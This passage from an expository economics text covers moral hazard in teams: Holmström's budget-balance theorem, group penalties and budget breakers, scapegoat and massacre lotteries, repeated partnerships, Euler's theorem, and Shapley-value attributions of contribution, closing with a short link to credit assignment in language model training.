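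The losses from an equal split are the same too. If version B has n members and output is n times the geometric mean of their efforts, the members can settle on an effort of 1/n each. Output and surplus are then the same as in the table. Like the pair, the members can also get stuck at zero effort.

In the running example, output at efficient efforts is just enough to pay both members their marginal products. The theorem still applies because the team can't make everyone's pay rise and fall by the full amount of any change in output. Popular explanations sometimes attribute the result to team production instead. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* explains that if a good outcome requires both my effort and yours, each of us has a marginal product equal to the whole value of the outcome, so there is not enough output to pay us both. This fairly describes a project that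 fails completely if either person shirks.

Extreme team production can even remove the problem. Suppose output is twice the smaller of the two efforts, as when two people carry a stretcher and can go only as fast as the slower one. The efficient efforts are still 1 and 1, and output is 2. If one member cuts his effort by a small amount, he saves about that amount, but output falls by twice as much, and his half of the loss is enough to deter him. Under an equal split, the efficient efforts are therefore an equilibrium, as is any lower level of effort that both members choose. Legros and Matthews list output of this type among their cases of full efficiency. The theorem doesn't apply because the output function has a corner where the efforts are equal, so a little less effort from one member lowers output but a little more adds nothing.

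Team production matters more for whether to form a team. In version A, two people working separately would achieve the full surplus of 1, and they lose a quarter of it by pooling their output and splitting it equally. In version B, neither can produce anything alone, so forming a team raises the surplus from zero to ¾. Holmström's theorem is about what happens once people share a total, whatever their reason.

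### What does not follow from the theorem

Holmström's theorem rules out full efficiency under every sharing rule, but it doesn't mean, as people sometimes think, that team members will do as little as possible. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) describes Holmström as having proved that, under equal sharing, the only equilibrium is for everyone to exert minimal effort. In version A, however, the only equilibrium under equal sharing is an effort of ½, well above the minimum of zero. Minimal effort does result when every unit of effort, including the first, costs a member more than his share of what it adds. The Erfurt students in the monitoring experiment were in that position without monitoring, since a contributed token returned only 0.6.

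The theorem also doesn't determine the size of the loss. The figure of 19 percent for a team of ten assumes an equal split and a cost of a²/2. If cost were a³/3, the efficient effort would still be 1, but under an equal split each of the ten members would supply about 0.32. Surplus would then be about 3.06 out of a possible 6.67, or 46 percent. The marginal cost of the first units of effort is lower with this curve, so even a tenth of the proceeds is enough to induce a fair amount of effort.

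Other rules can do much better than an equal split. *Contract Theory* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for Holmström's Nobel Prize, states that sharing joint output always leads to inefficiency, but adds in a footnote that schemes which divide all the output can often come close to full efficiency. Legros shows how the two members in version A can come close to full efficiency if they sometimes deliberately supply the wrong effort and agree to large fines for certain outputs. Legros and Matthews extend the result to a large class of teams, and find that only the size of the fines members can bear limits how close they can get.

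The theorem also doesn't show that partnerships must fail. Legros lists law firms, medical group practices, consulting firms and worker cooperatives among the partnerships that survive, and cites the economist Sherwin Rosen's argument that their survival suggests their losses are tolerable. This is reasonable evidence against losses as large as those in the table's bottom row, since a law firm with 100 partners that achieved 2 percent of its potential would presumably not last long. It is much weaker evidence that such firms are close to efficient, because their competitors have incentive problems too. Survival also can't show which of the theorem's premises fails. Law partners record their hours, see some of one another's work and often stay together for years, so the premises of a single period and of pay based on output alone are both doubtful for them.

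## Ways around the impossibility: penalties, randomization and repetition

Holmström's theorem depends on several premises, and a team that drops one of them may be able to get efficient effort. The most direct way is to stop dividing all the output among the members. If they agree in advance to a penalty when output falls short, they can all lose money at once, and no member receives what another forfeits.

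### Group penalties

Suppose in version A, where output is a₁ + a₂, each member receives 1 if output reaches 2 and nothing otherwise. If one member supplies an effort of 1, the other gets a payoff of 1 − ½ = 0.5 by doing the same. If he supplies any less, he gets no pay, and his payoff is at most zero. Efforts of 1 and 1 are therefore an equilibrium. If output falls even slightly below 2, total pay drops from 2 to 0, which is impossible under a rule that always divides all the output between the members.

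Zero effort by both members is also an equilibrium. A member whose partner does nothing would have to supply an effort of 2 to reach the target, at a cost of 2²/2 = 2, in return for pay of 1. Uneven efforts can be an equilibrium too, because the target fixes only the total. If member 1 supplies 0.6, member 2 does best to supply 1.4. After the cost of effort, member 1 is left with 0.82 and member 2 with 0.02, so the surplus is 0.84 instead of 1.

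Border gives a more general version of the rule. Each member receives a bonus if output reaches the efficient level. Each bonus exceeds the cost of that member's efficient effort, and the bonuses add up to less than the output. Bonuses of 0.9 satisfy these conditions in version A and leave 0.2 unclaimed even when everyone works.

A team would struggle to enforce such a rule on itself. If output were 1.9, the members would rather share it than throw it away, and if they expected to share it, the rule would in effect divide all output among them again. Holmström's solution was to promise the forfeited output to an outsider, who would have no wish to waive the penalty. Such an outsider is a budget breaker, someone who keeps or supplies the difference when pay does not add up to output. 鵜野 (2024), in *階層組織の失敗*, a Japanese review of this literature, points out that the budget breaker's role is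 passive. Unlike Alchian and Demsetz's monitor, a budget breaker doesn't have to watch anyone, and should contribute nothing to production.

### Full marginal shares

With an outsider, the team can also pay each member the whole output, x, minus a fee of 1. Each member then supplies an effort of 1 whatever his partner does, which gets rid of the bad equilibria. Total pay is 2x − 2, so the outsider receives 2 − x and has to put money in when output is above 2.

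The fee grows with the size of the team. With ten members, efficient output in version A is 10, each member receives x − 9, and the outsider receives 9(10 − x). If four of the ten stopped working, output would be 6, each of the ten would owe 3, and the outsider would collect 36. Members with little wealth could not credibly promise to pay such sums.

### An outsider who gains from failure

Under both rules, the outsider does better when the team does worse. Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, argued that this creates a moral hazard for the outsider too. Under the group penalty, he could secretly offer member 1 a bribe of 1.01 to cut his effort from 1 to 0.99. Output would fall to 1.99, so neither member would receive his pay of 1, and the outsider would take everything. He would keep 0.98 after paying the bribe, compared with nothing if the team had succeeded.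 Member 1 would be slightly better off, and member 2 would receive nothing for his effort.

Giving the outsider a stake in success does not solve the problem. With bonuses of 0.9, he receives 0.2 when the team reaches its target, but he could keep nearly 1.1 by bribing one member with 0.9 to make the team fall slightly short. His gain is roughly the bonuses he avoids paying the other members, so in a ten-member team with bonuses of 1 it would be about 9. Full marginal shares reduce the outsider's temptation but do not remove it. He could pay member 1 just over 0.5 to stop working altogether, collect 1, and keep nearly 0.5.

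Eswaran and Kotwal offered this as a reason why active monitoring is more common than budget breaking, even though budget breaking would save the cost of supervision. Gaynor (1989) replied in *The presence of moral hazard in budget breaking* that a suitable payment scheme can remove the outsider's incentive to cheat. 鵜野 sets out his proposals and the objections Thomas Hammond and Gary Miller raised to them in 1992.

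One proposal relies on the members observing the output themselves. If effort alone determines output, and the group penalty deters ordinary shirking, a shortfall is evidence that the outsider bribed a member. The members could then dismiss him, and the contract could send the forfeited output to charity. But Hammond and Miller object that members with enough power to dismiss the outsider could also take back the money he was supposed to keep, so the penalty would no longer deter shirking. A charity that received the money would also have the same reason to offer bribes that the outsider had.

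Gaynor also suggested that competition for the outsider's job could deter him from cheating. The job requires no work, so rivals would do it for free, and one of them would replace an outsider who had profited from a shortfall. This threat would have little effect on an outsider about to retire. If the members respond by dismissing him one period early, he has a reason to cheat in the period before that, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

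A fixed fee would make the outsider indifferent to the result. He might get 0.2 whatever happens, while each member gets 0.9 for reaching the target. But if output were 1.9, the remaining 1.7 would have to go to somebody, and that person would gain from failure. An outsider on a fixed fee would also have little reason to measure output carefully.

The members may not be able to check the output either. In 1988 the chemical company Du Pont introduced a plan that gave employees in its fibers division no bonus if profits came in below 80 percent of a target. A union representative at a nylon plant asked how workers would know whether they had reached it, and some feared that management would use write-downs to erase the profit. An outsider who keeps the accounts can cheat without bribing anyone. But where everyone can see the output, bribery is harder than the theory suggests, because a member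 who slackens before being paid has to trust the outsider to pay him and can hardly sue if the outsider doesn't.

### Targets and luck

Noise in output makes a target work even less well. Let output in version A be a₁ + a₂ plus a random amount equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. If each member still gets a bonus of 1 when output reaches 2, efforts of 1 each earn it only half the time. An extra unit of effort raises the chance of success by ½, so it is worth only 0.5 to the member who supplies it. A member whose partner supplies 1 would therefore cut his own effort to ½. But a member whose partner supplies ½ does best to supply nothing, and the only equilibrium is for both to supply nothing.

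Doubling the bonus to 2 makes an extra unit of effort worth 1 again and restores efforts of 1 and 1 as an equilibrium. The outsider must then pay 4 whenever the team succeeds, although output never exceeds 3, and he recovers the money by taking the whole output when the team fails. Small amounts of noise are much easier to handle. If luck never moves output by more than 0.1, the team can set the target at 1.9 and the bonuses at 0.95. Members who work fully always reach the target, while a member who cuts his effort by 0.01 saves about 0.01 and runs a 5 percent risk of losing 0.95.

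Full marginal shares still work however noisy output is, as long as the noise averages out to zero, because a member's expected pay still rises by exactly what he adds. But each member then bears all of the risk in the team's output instead of a fraction of it. Noise also weakens Gaynor's first proposal because, as Hammond and Miller observed, workers can't easily tell sabotage from ordinary wear when a machine breaks down.

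### Scapegoats and massacres

A team whose members dislike risk can use one of Rasmusen's lotteries instead of an outsider. Under the scapegoat contract, if output falls short, the team picks one member at random to pay a fine, and the others share the output and the fine. Under the massacre contract, everyone pays a fine except one randomly chosen member, who collects the fines and the whole output.

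With two members the contracts are the same. A coin toss decides who pays a fine of w and who receives x + w, so total pay is always x. To see how large the fine must be, suppose that each member values a gamble at its average payment minus k times its variance, which is the average squared distance from that average. The coin toss has an average of x/2 and a variance of (x/2 + w)². (Rasmusen himself uses a different formula for risk aversion.)

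If k were zero, the coin toss would be no worse than an equal split, and a member could raise his payoff from 0.5 to 0.625 by cutting his effort to ½. If k is ¼, the risk is enough to deter him without a fine, because the most he can get by cutting his effort is 0.5. If k is only 0.01, the fine has to be about 2.8, nearly three times what he normally earns. As k approaches zero, the required fine grows without limit.

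The two contracts differ greatly in larger teams. With ten members, a fine of 1, and an output just under 10, the scapegoat contract makes one member pay 1 and gives each of the other nine about 1.22. The massacre contract makes nine members pay 1 and gives the tenth about 19. Average pay is the same, but the massacre contract has 81 times the variance, and the extra risk deters members who would gamble on not being the scapegoat. Rasmusen proved that for identical members, the massacre contract produces efficient effort whenever any contract that divides all the output can do so.

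These contracts have their own enforcement problem. Once output has fallen short, every member would prefer a safe division to the lottery, so they might agree to cancel it. The winners would refuse to cancel it after the draw, so Rasmusen suggests holding the draw after the members have worked but before anyone knows the output. Only a shirker would object, because the draw does not harm a team that has worked as it should.

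There is no outsider who would benefit if the team failed. Rasmusen considers the absence of production noise the main weakness of his model. If output is sometimes low through bad luck, members who have done nothing wrong will face the lottery, and the massacre contract may then do worse than the scapegoat contract. Both contracts can also have other equilibria in which some members supply too little effort or too much.

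### Shirking on purpose

The nearly efficient schemes of Legros and Matthews work because one member occasionally shirks on purpose, which makes output more informative about the others. The schemes don't rely on members disliking risk.

In version A, let member 2 always supply an effort of 1. Member 1 usually supplies 1 as well, but with probability p he secretly does nothing. Output is then either 2 or 1. If member 2 supplies 1, output is at least 1 whatever member 1 does, so an output below 1 proves that member 2 supplied less. The team can then fine member 2 and give member 1 both the fine and the whole output.

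Outputs between 1 and 2 remain ambiguous. In that range, let member 1 receive ½ + (x − 1)²/2 and member 2 receive the rest. Member 1's payoff is then ½ at any effort between 0 and 1, so he is willing to randomize. If member 2 knew that member 1 was working, he could gain about 0.25 by cutting his effort to about ½. But if he slackens when member 1 is idle, he pays the fine. When p is small, p times the fine must be at least about 0.25 to deter him. The exact minimum fine is (1 − p)²/(2p(2 − p)).

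| Probability that member 1 does nothing | Surplus (efficient = 1) | Fine needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 25 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 250 |

At a probability of 0.5, the scheme does no better than an equal split. At 0.1, it achieves 95 percent of the efficient surplus with a fine of about twice member 2's normal pay. Achieving 99.5 percent requires a fine 12 times as large. Member 2 always works in equilibrium, so nobody pays the fine, but he has to believe that he would pay it if caught shirking. He has no reason to believe this if the fine is 25 and he owns less than that.

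The scheme would be hard to run in practice. Member 1 has to be unpredictable, since member 2 could safely slack off if he knew when member 1 was going to work. Bad luck on a day when member 1 is idle could also push output below 1, and member 2 would be fined even though he had worked. Gershkov, Li and Schweinzer (2015) point out in *How to share it out* that if only one member knows how productive the team's work is, schemes of this kind also give him a reason to exaggerate its productivity.

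Legros and Matsushima found that, for teams that can use noise in output to reach full efficiency, only the members' average ability to pay matters, so a rich partner can make up for a poor one.

### Contests within a team

The schemes so far use only the team's total output. Gershkov and colleagues add a noisy ranking of the members' efforts and base each member's share of output on his rank. The team can then get efficient effort and still divide all of its output among the members.

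A contest in version A shows why. Let member 1's chance of ranking first be a₁/(a₁ + a₂), his share of total effort, and let the winner take the whole output. Member 1's expected pay is then (a₁ + a₂) × a₁/(a₁ + a₂) = a₁, which is what his effort adds to output. Both members therefore supply an effort of 1. With a more accurate ranking, the winner's and loser's shares can be closer together. If member 1's chance of ranking first is a₁²/(a₁² + a₂²), giving the winner 75 percent of output and the loser 25 percent is enough to induce the same effort.

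Gershkov and colleagues extend the result to a team whose leader has private information, such as a doctor who has examined a patient and works with several nurses. A contract based on output, rank and the leader's report can induce the leader to report honestly and everyone to work efficiently. This is generally impossible if several members have private information and differ in how they affect output. They also describe two other ways of using extra information. Strausz (1999) showed that a team can be efficient if its members work in sequence and see what their predecessors did, and Battaglini (2006) showed that a team can be efficient if its output has enough separate dimensions.

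In a contest, pay depends heavily on luck. In the winner-takes-all version, if two members both work fully, one receives 2 and the other receives 0, at random. Rasmusen's lottery also creates large differences in pay, but only after a shortfall, so when output is free of noise, risk-averse members would find the lottery much easier to accept than the contest. This contest also gives a member no reason to help his partner, because his expected pay depends only on his own effort.

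### Repetition

If the same members work together for many periods, they can punish a shortfall by working less afterwards. Suppose the two members of version A split output equally in every period. Each supplies an effort of 1 as long as output has always been 2. After any shortfall, both revert permanently to the one-period equilibrium, in which each supplies an effort of ½. Nobody needs to know who was responsible, because the reversion hurts both members.

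Each member's payoff is 0.5 per period while both work fully. A member who shirks gets 0.625 once and 0.375 in every later period, so he gains 0.125 today and loses 0.125 in each period after that. The discount factor δ is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period, so the later losses are worth 0.125 × δ/(1 − δ) today. They are at least as large as the gain if δ is at least ½.

The same threshold applies to a team of any size, because a member's immediate gain from slacking equals the loss in each later period. With n members, both are (n − 1)²/(2n²), which is 0.405 for a team of ten. An equal split therefore performs very badly in a large team that works together only once, but it can work well if the team stays together and sees its output without noise.

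Repetition gets around the theorem because total payoffs can fall by more than output does. After a shortfall of 0.01, the two members lose 0.25 of surplus in every later period, and no one collects it. Since this punishment hurts both members, they may prefer to forgive each other and start again, and if they expect to do so, the threat doesn't deter them. Cooperation also fails if everyone knows when the team will break up. They would all shirk in the last period whatever had happened before, so they have nothing to lose by shirking in the period before it, and so on back to the first.

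### Repetition with noisy output

Noise makes repetition less effective because a team has to punish bad results that are nobody's fault. In the partnership game of Radner and colleagues, a project either succeeds or fails, and the probability of success is the sum of two partners' efforts, up to a maximum of 1. In one version, success is worth 1 to each partner, and effort a costs the partner who supplies it 2.8a². Efficient efforts are about 0.36 each and give each partner a payoff of 0.357. In a single period, the partners supply half as much effort and get 0.268 each. Repeated play can raise this to at most 0.30, however patient the partners are, as long as they discount the future at all.

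In that best equilibrium, the partners work harder than is efficient. Each supplies effort ½, which makes success certain, and after any failure they revert to the one-period equilibrium forever. At the efficient efforts, the project would fail 29 percent of the time even if neither partner slacked, and each failure would have to leave both worse off. They do better by overworking so that the project never fails by chance.

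Radner and colleagues explain why patience doesn't remove the loss. Each partner must do better after a success than after a failure, or he would slacken. Since a failure doesn't show who slackened, both must be rewarded and punished together, so the team can't just transfer money from one to the other. If only one partner's effort were hidden, the other could gain when he lost and lose when he gained, and nothing would be wasted. Radner (1986), in *Repeated Partnership Games with Imperfect Monitoring and No Discounting*, showed that partners avoid the problem if they don't discount the future and care only about their long-run average payoff, because a punishment that lasts for a limited time doesn't affect that average.

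*Optimal Sharing Rules in Repeated Partnerships* (Kobayashi, Ohta and Sekiguchi, 2008) gives a formula for the loss when each partner can only work or shirk and the result is only good or bad. Let L be the probability of a bad result when one partner shirks, divided by its probability when both work. Each partner's loss per period is his immediate gain from shirking divided by L − 1. If shirking raises the chance of a bad result from 10 to 20 percent, L is 2 and the loss equals the gain from shirking. If it raises the chance to 40 percent, L is 4 and the loss is a third of that gain. The loss is therefore smaller when a bad result is stronger evidence of shirking, but greater patience doesn't reduce it.

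They also found that the best sharing rule depends on patience. Unless the project is productive enough for both to work in a single period, impatient partners should give the whole output to the more productive one, who then works alone. Patient partners in a sufficiently productive project should share more evenly so that both work. If one of them is better in every respect, he should receive the smaller share, because he is less tempted to shirk and the money motivates his partner more. A budget breaker can help moderately patient partners but adds nothing for very patient ones.

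The loss persists because there are too few possible results to tell the partners apart. In *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) showed that sufficiently patient players can reach any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what he could guarantee himself, if the public results distinguish between the players well enough. Their central condition is that, starting from some actions, no change by one player produces the same probabilities of public results as a change by another.

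A restaurant run by a cook and a waiter could meet this condition. A lazy cook causes more complaints about the food, and a lazy waiter causes more complaints about delays. Any one complaint may be bad luck, but a run of one kind suggests which partner is lazy. The restaurant can then shift future income from him to his colleague, which punishes him without reducing the pair's total income. In version A, the total gives no clue to who was lazy, with or without noise. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet review how partnerships can use such clues, both through payments within a period and through repetition.

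Large groups need much more information. In *Repeated Games with Many Players*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021) vary together the number of players N, the discount factor δ and the amount of information K in the public signal. If (1 − δ)N/K grows without limit, the players can do no better than people who care almost entirely about the present. Cooperation is possible if (1 − δ)N log(N)/K shrinks to zero, for instance when a random audit is equally likely to check any player's action. A noisy total that supports cooperation among five partners may therefore be useless for 500, whatever punishments they use.

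A lasting team whose members see one another's efforts may still need an outsider if the members have private information. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (Garicano, Meirowitz and Rayo, 2017) studies partners who pay each other bonuses that no court enforces. The partners can reach full efficiency on their own if each privately knows something about how effort affects output, but they need a budget breaker if each privately knows how costly his own effort is, because honest reporting requires each of them to receive the full value of any change in surplus.

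### The escapes compared

| Escape | Premise dropped | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group penalty | The members receive all the output | An outsider to take forfeited output, and a total that everyone can verify | The outsider may bribe a member or falsify the total; everyone may do nothing; wide noise requires very large bonuses |
| Full marginal shares | The members receive all the output | Members who can pay large fees, and an outsider who can cover windfalls | The outsider gains from failure; each member bears all the team's luck |
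| Scapegoat or massacre lottery | Members don't mind risk | Strong dislike of risk or large fines, and a draw that nobody can cancel | Bad luck exposes members who worked to the lottery |
| Occasional deliberate shirking | Every member always supplies efficient effort | Secret randomization, and fines that grow as shirking becomes rarer | Members can't pay the fines; noise leads to fines for members who worked |
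| Contest | Pay depends on output alone | A verifiable ranking of efforts, even if noisy | Luck decides much of each member's pay |
| Repetition without noise | The team works together once | A discount factor of at least ½ in version A, and no known final period | Members forgive shortfalls |
| Repetition with noise | The team works together once | Patience, and results that point to different members | A loss persists if results don't show who slackened; large groups need far more information |

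## What one part contributed: marginal products, Euler's theorem and the Shapley value

Rankings, audits and customers' complaints give a team some evidence of who worked, but even a complete record of everyone's effort would not determine how much of the output each member produced. Economists measure contributions in several ways, which give different results.

### Three measures

One measure of a member's contribution multiplies his effort by his marginal product, as if every unit of his effort were worth as much as the last. Another, the loss from removal, is how much output would fall if he did nothing. Machine learning researchers use versions of this measure to train teams of programs. A third is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It is the amount a member adds to output when he joins the team, averaged over every order in which the members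 could join one at a time. In version B with efforts of 1 and 1, a member adds nothing if he joins first and 2 if he joins second, so his Shapley value is 1.

The table shows all three measures when both efforts are 1. It adds a third team, whose output is 2a₁a₂. All three teams produce 2.

| Contribution of each member | Version A: a₁ + a₂ | Version B: 2√(a₁a₂) | Third team: 2a₁a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
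| Marginal product times effort | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Loss from removal | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The measures agree in version A because what a member adds never depends on his partner. In version B, the losses from removing each member add up to more than the output, but in other cases they can add up to less. If two guards watch a gate that either could watch alone, removing either one makes no difference, so by this measure neither contributes anything.

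Marginal product and loss from removal both compare actual output with what it would have been at some lower effort. A member's contribution is therefore defined only once we specify what he would have done instead. If member 1 in version B cut his effort from 1 to 0, output would fall by 2. If he cut it to ½, output would fall by 0.59, or 1.17 per unit of effort withdrawn. If he cut it to 0.99, the loss per unit would be almost exactly 1.

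### Euler's theorem

Suppose a team pays each member his marginal product for every unit of effort. Whether these payments add up to output depends on what happens when everyone's effort changes in the same proportion. A production function f is homogeneous of degree r if multiplying every effort by t multiplies output by tʳ:

f(ta₁, ta₂) = tʳ f(a₁, a₂)

Doubling both efforts doubles output in versions A and B, so r is 1, which economists call constant returns to scale. In the third team it quadruples output, so r is 2.

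To get Euler's theorem, differentiate both sides with respect to t. On the left, each effort taᵢ grows at the rate aᵢ, so output grows at the rate a₁f₁ + a₂f₂, where fᵢ is member i's marginal product. On the right, the derivative is r tʳ⁻¹ f(a₁, a₂). Setting t to 1 gives

a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ = r f(a₁, a₂).

The left side is the team's total pay, so marginal-product payments add up to r times output. When r is 1, they use up the output exactly, even if the members depend heavily on one another, as in version B. In the third team, each marginal product is 2 when both efforts are 1, so the payments add up to 4, but output is only 2. If output were 2(a₁a₂)^¼, r would be ½, and at the same efforts each member would receive ½, leaving half of the output over.

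Große objects to Alchian and Demsetz that paying everyone his marginal product leaves no residual for the monitor. This objection is therefore right under constant or increasing returns to scale but wrong under decreasing returns.

### Clark's law and its critics

In the late nineteenth century, economists hoped that this arithmetic would explain how an economy divides its income. John Bates Clark argued that competition pays every input its marginal product and that these payments exhaust the total. In 1899 he presented this as a natural law that would give each input "the amount of wealth which that agent creates". Philip Wicksteed had proved the adding-up result for constant returns in 1894. Lee (2010) points out in *The product exhaustion theorem* that Wicksteed did not connect it with Euler's work. A. W. Flux made the connection, also in 1894.

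Wicksteed at first believed that constant returns were more or less universal. HET Website's *The Neoclassical Theory of Distribution*, a history of the debate, recounts how Vilfredo Pareto and Francis Edgeworth attacked him for ignoring monopoly and indivisible equipment. Edgeworth also mocked him by comparing him to an ancient sage who held that justice was a perfect cube. Wicksteed later withdrew the claim.

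Knut Wicksell, building on Léon Walras, argued that competition would bring about constant returns. Suppose anyone can either hire the other inputs and keep the residual, or work for someone else and receive his marginal product. If returns are decreasing, the residual is larger than the marginal product, so everyone wants to be an employer, and they bid up one another's pay until the advantage disappears. If returns are increasing, everyone wants to be an employee, and pay falls. Firms settle at a scale where both roles pay the same, and at that scale returns are constant. The argument works for a market with many rival firms, but not for a single team whose members can't work elsewhere.

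John Hobson raised a different objection, based on the output lost when a unit of an input is removed. Friedrich von Wieser had already given an example in which three units produce 10 together but only 3 each when used separately. Removing one unit leaves 6, a loss of 4, so crediting each unit with its loss gives a total of 12, more than the 10 produced. Edgeworth, Clark and Alfred Marshall replied that marginal products concern tiny changes, and these units were too large. *Economic essays* also answers Hobson's charge of double counting with Euler's theorem, but concedes that the shares may not add up to total output when output does not rise in proportion to the inputs.

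Workers often come in whole units. Pullen (2001), in *A Linguistic Analysis of the Marginal Productivity Theory of Distribution*, imagines a man who cannot budge a log until a second man joins him, after which they roll it 20 metres and earn $10. Pullen objects that marginal-product pay would give the whole $10 to the second man. But if the men are identical, there is no fact about which of them is the second. The problem is that each could claim the $10, so their claims would total $20 when they earned only $10.

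Pullen's main point is that the extra output that follows when a laborer joins a farm is not the product *of* that laborer alone, because he used the farm's land and tools to produce it. This is right, and it undermines Clark's claim that people receive what they create. But there can still be something left to pay for the equipment when the last laborer receives everything he adds, although Pullen argues otherwise. In an example from HET Website, a field yields 10 with one laborer, 18 with two and 24 with three, so the third adds 6. If all three receive 6, wages come to 18, and 6 is left for the owner of the field.

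HET Website takes that leftover as a sign that returns are not constant, but this overlooks the field as an input. The crop could be 11L − L²/T, where L is labor and T is land, which has constant returns and matches all three figures for a single field. With three laborers, the marginal product of labor is 5 and that of land is 9, so the total is 3 × 5 + 9 = 24. (The wage is 5 rather than 6 because it is based on a small increment of labor instead of a whole laborer.) The marginal products add up to the whole crop, but this doesn't show that the owner of the field created 9 units of it.

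### The Shapley value

The Shapley value always adds up to the output, whatever the returns to scale. It starts from a list of what every possible coalition of members could produce without the others. Shapley proved that only one way of dividing the output satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to what the whole group produces. (This says nothing about efficient effort.)
- Symmetry: two members who add the same amount to every coalition receive the same.
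- Null player: a member who adds nothing to any coalition receives nothing.
- Additivity: if the same people have two separate projects, each person's value in the two combined is the sum of his values in each.

The Shapley value can differ a great deal from marginal-product pay. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, considers a landlord and landless peasants who can grow nothing without his field. With the crops of 10, 18 and 24, the landlord adds nothing if he arrives first, 10 if he arrives second, 18 if third and 24 if last. His value is the average, 13. The three peasants share the other 11 and get about 3.67 each, well below a wage of 5 or 6. If the crop curve had a different shape, the peasants could do better under the Shapley value than under the wage.

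The landlord does no work, so his value of 13 comes from his right to keep people off the field. If any peasant could use the field without his permission, each peasant's value would be 8. The Shapley value is calculated with property rights taken as given, so it can't be used to judge whether they are fair.

The axioms are open to dispute as a basis for pay. Efficiency in Shapley's sense amounts to budget balance, which by Holmström's theorem leads to inefficient effort when pay depends on output alone. The null-player axiom would deny pay to a researcher whose careful experiment led nowhere, if the calculation covers only what the team actually produced. Symmetry ignores how much effort each person makes. If one member of version B supplies 4 units of effort and the other supplies 1, output is 4 and each has a Shapley value of 2, because neither could produce anything alone.

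Additivity is the hardest axiom to defend as a principle of fairness, but other axioms can replace it. *Advances in Value Theory* (1990) reviews Peyton Young's result, which drops both additivity and the null-player axiom and requires instead that a member's value depend only on what he adds to each coalition. Basteck and Huettner (2023) replace additivity with immunity to manipulation: no coalition may gain by shifting output among its own subgroups or by becoming less productive. The condition on becoming less productive is useful for setting pay because it removes one reason for sabotage, but it doesn't remove the reason for slacking, since a slacker gains by saving effort even if his pay goes down.

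Game theorists also ask which divisions are stable. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) treats the core and the Shapley value as the two central concepts. A division is in the core if no coalition could do better by leaving. In version B, every division of the 2 that gives neither member a negative amount is in the core, because a member who leaves gets nothing. In another of Shapley's examples, a pair of gloves sells for $1, one person has a left glove, and two people each have a right one. The only division in the core gives the whole dollar to the owner of the left glove, because he can always trade with whichever of the other two asks for less. The right-glove owners get nothing, although their Shapley values are about 17 cents each.

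These differences can disappear when there are many small participants. Aumann and Shapley (1970), in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, IV*, proved that under constant returns and some further conditions the core shrinks to a single division, which is the Shapley value. A formula in Shapley's paper connects this result with Euler's theorem. If each input consists of many tiny pieces arriving in random order, the pieces present at any moment are roughly a scaled-down copy of the whole. An input's value is therefore its marginal product averaged over every scale t from 0 to 1. For a function of degree r, marginal products at scale t are tʳ⁻¹ times their full-scale size, and the average of tʳ⁻¹ is 1/r. The Shapley payments are the marginal-product payments divided by r, so they add up to total output. In the third team, this reduces each member's payment from 2 to 1.

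Calculating Shapley values takes a lot of computation when the members all differ. A team of n has 2ⁿ coalitions, which is 1,024 for ten members, about a million for 20 and about 10¹⁵ for 50. Firms also hardly ever know what they would have produced with a random half of their staff. Software is easier to rerun with parts removed. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes SCAR, a method that treats segments of a model's written reasoning as the players and estimates their Shapley values from a sample of coalitions. Using it still requires deciding how an argument should proceed when segments from its middle are missing.

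### Efficient effort without an agreed division

If the team can see effort, this disagreement doesn't prevent efficient effort. Suppose each member in version B earns a wage of 1 per unit of effort. A member who supplies effort a gets a payoff of a − a²/2, which is greatest at a = 1 whatever his partner does. Both members therefore supply 1, and their wages total 2, which equals output.

At unequal efforts, total wages would exceed output. If member 2 supplied only ½, wages would be 1.5 and output 1.41. But everyone can see who fell short, so the team can deduct the missing 0.09 from his pay. More generally, when one member departs from an effort of 1, his partner can receive 1 while he receives the rest. He then bears the full effect of his choice on output, so he does best to supply 1, and pay always adds up to output. Holmström's theorem doesn't apply because pay no longer depends on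 output alone.

The rule just described works even when the team cannot afford to pay marginal-product wages. Suppose the third team's effort cost is ⅔a³, since with a cost of a²/2 its surplus would grow without limit. Efforts of 1 and 1 are then efficient, but wages equal to marginal product would total 4. Under the rule, each member receives 1 for an effort that costs him ⅔, and no member gains by supplying a different amount.

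Agreement about contributions does not produce effort either. In version B, each member's Shapley value is √(a₁a₂), which is half of the output. A team that paid each member his Shapley value would therefore split its output equally, and its members would settle on efforts of ½, or even zero. Hidden effort is what blocks efficiency in Holmström's teams, and the lack of a unique way to divide the output is a separate problem.

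*Marginal Productivity Analysis in Teams* (2002) distinguishes the practical difficulty of finding marginal products in a team from the fundamental impossibility of finding them when the inputs have synergy. "Impossibility" seems too strong for version B, which has plenty of synergy, yet anyone who knows the production function can calculate a marginal product of 1. It fits the two stretcher carriers better, since neither has a single marginal product when they move at the pace of the slower one. Metering effort instead, as Alchian and Demsetz suggest, works in both cases if effort is easy enough to observe.

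### Learning a contribution from data

The examples so far have assumed that everyone knows the production function. In practice, people usually have to learn it from experience, which may not be informative. An employer whose records show efforts of 1 and 1 and an output of 2 every day cannot tell whether he has version A, version B or the third team, and another year of identical days would not help. He needs days on which someone's effort changes, and he needs to know why it changed. If a loader takes time off only when there is little cargo, the records will exaggerate how much his absence reduces output.

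The same problem arises in training language models, which often receive a single reward after thousands of words or dozens of actions. Zhang defines the credit due to an action as the expected reward when the system takes it minus the expected reward when it takes a specified alternative. In both cases, the system starts from the same state and follows the same procedure afterwards. The credit depends on the alternative chosen, just as the result in the effort example depends on whether effort is cut to 0 or to ½.

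If experimenters can restore the exact state that preceded the action, they can run the system with and without the action and average the difference. Zhang proves that this gives an unbiased estimate of the credit. If they can't restore the state and have no reliable assumptions about how the system chose its action, they may not be able to tell from a record of texts, actions and rewards even whether the action helped or hurt.

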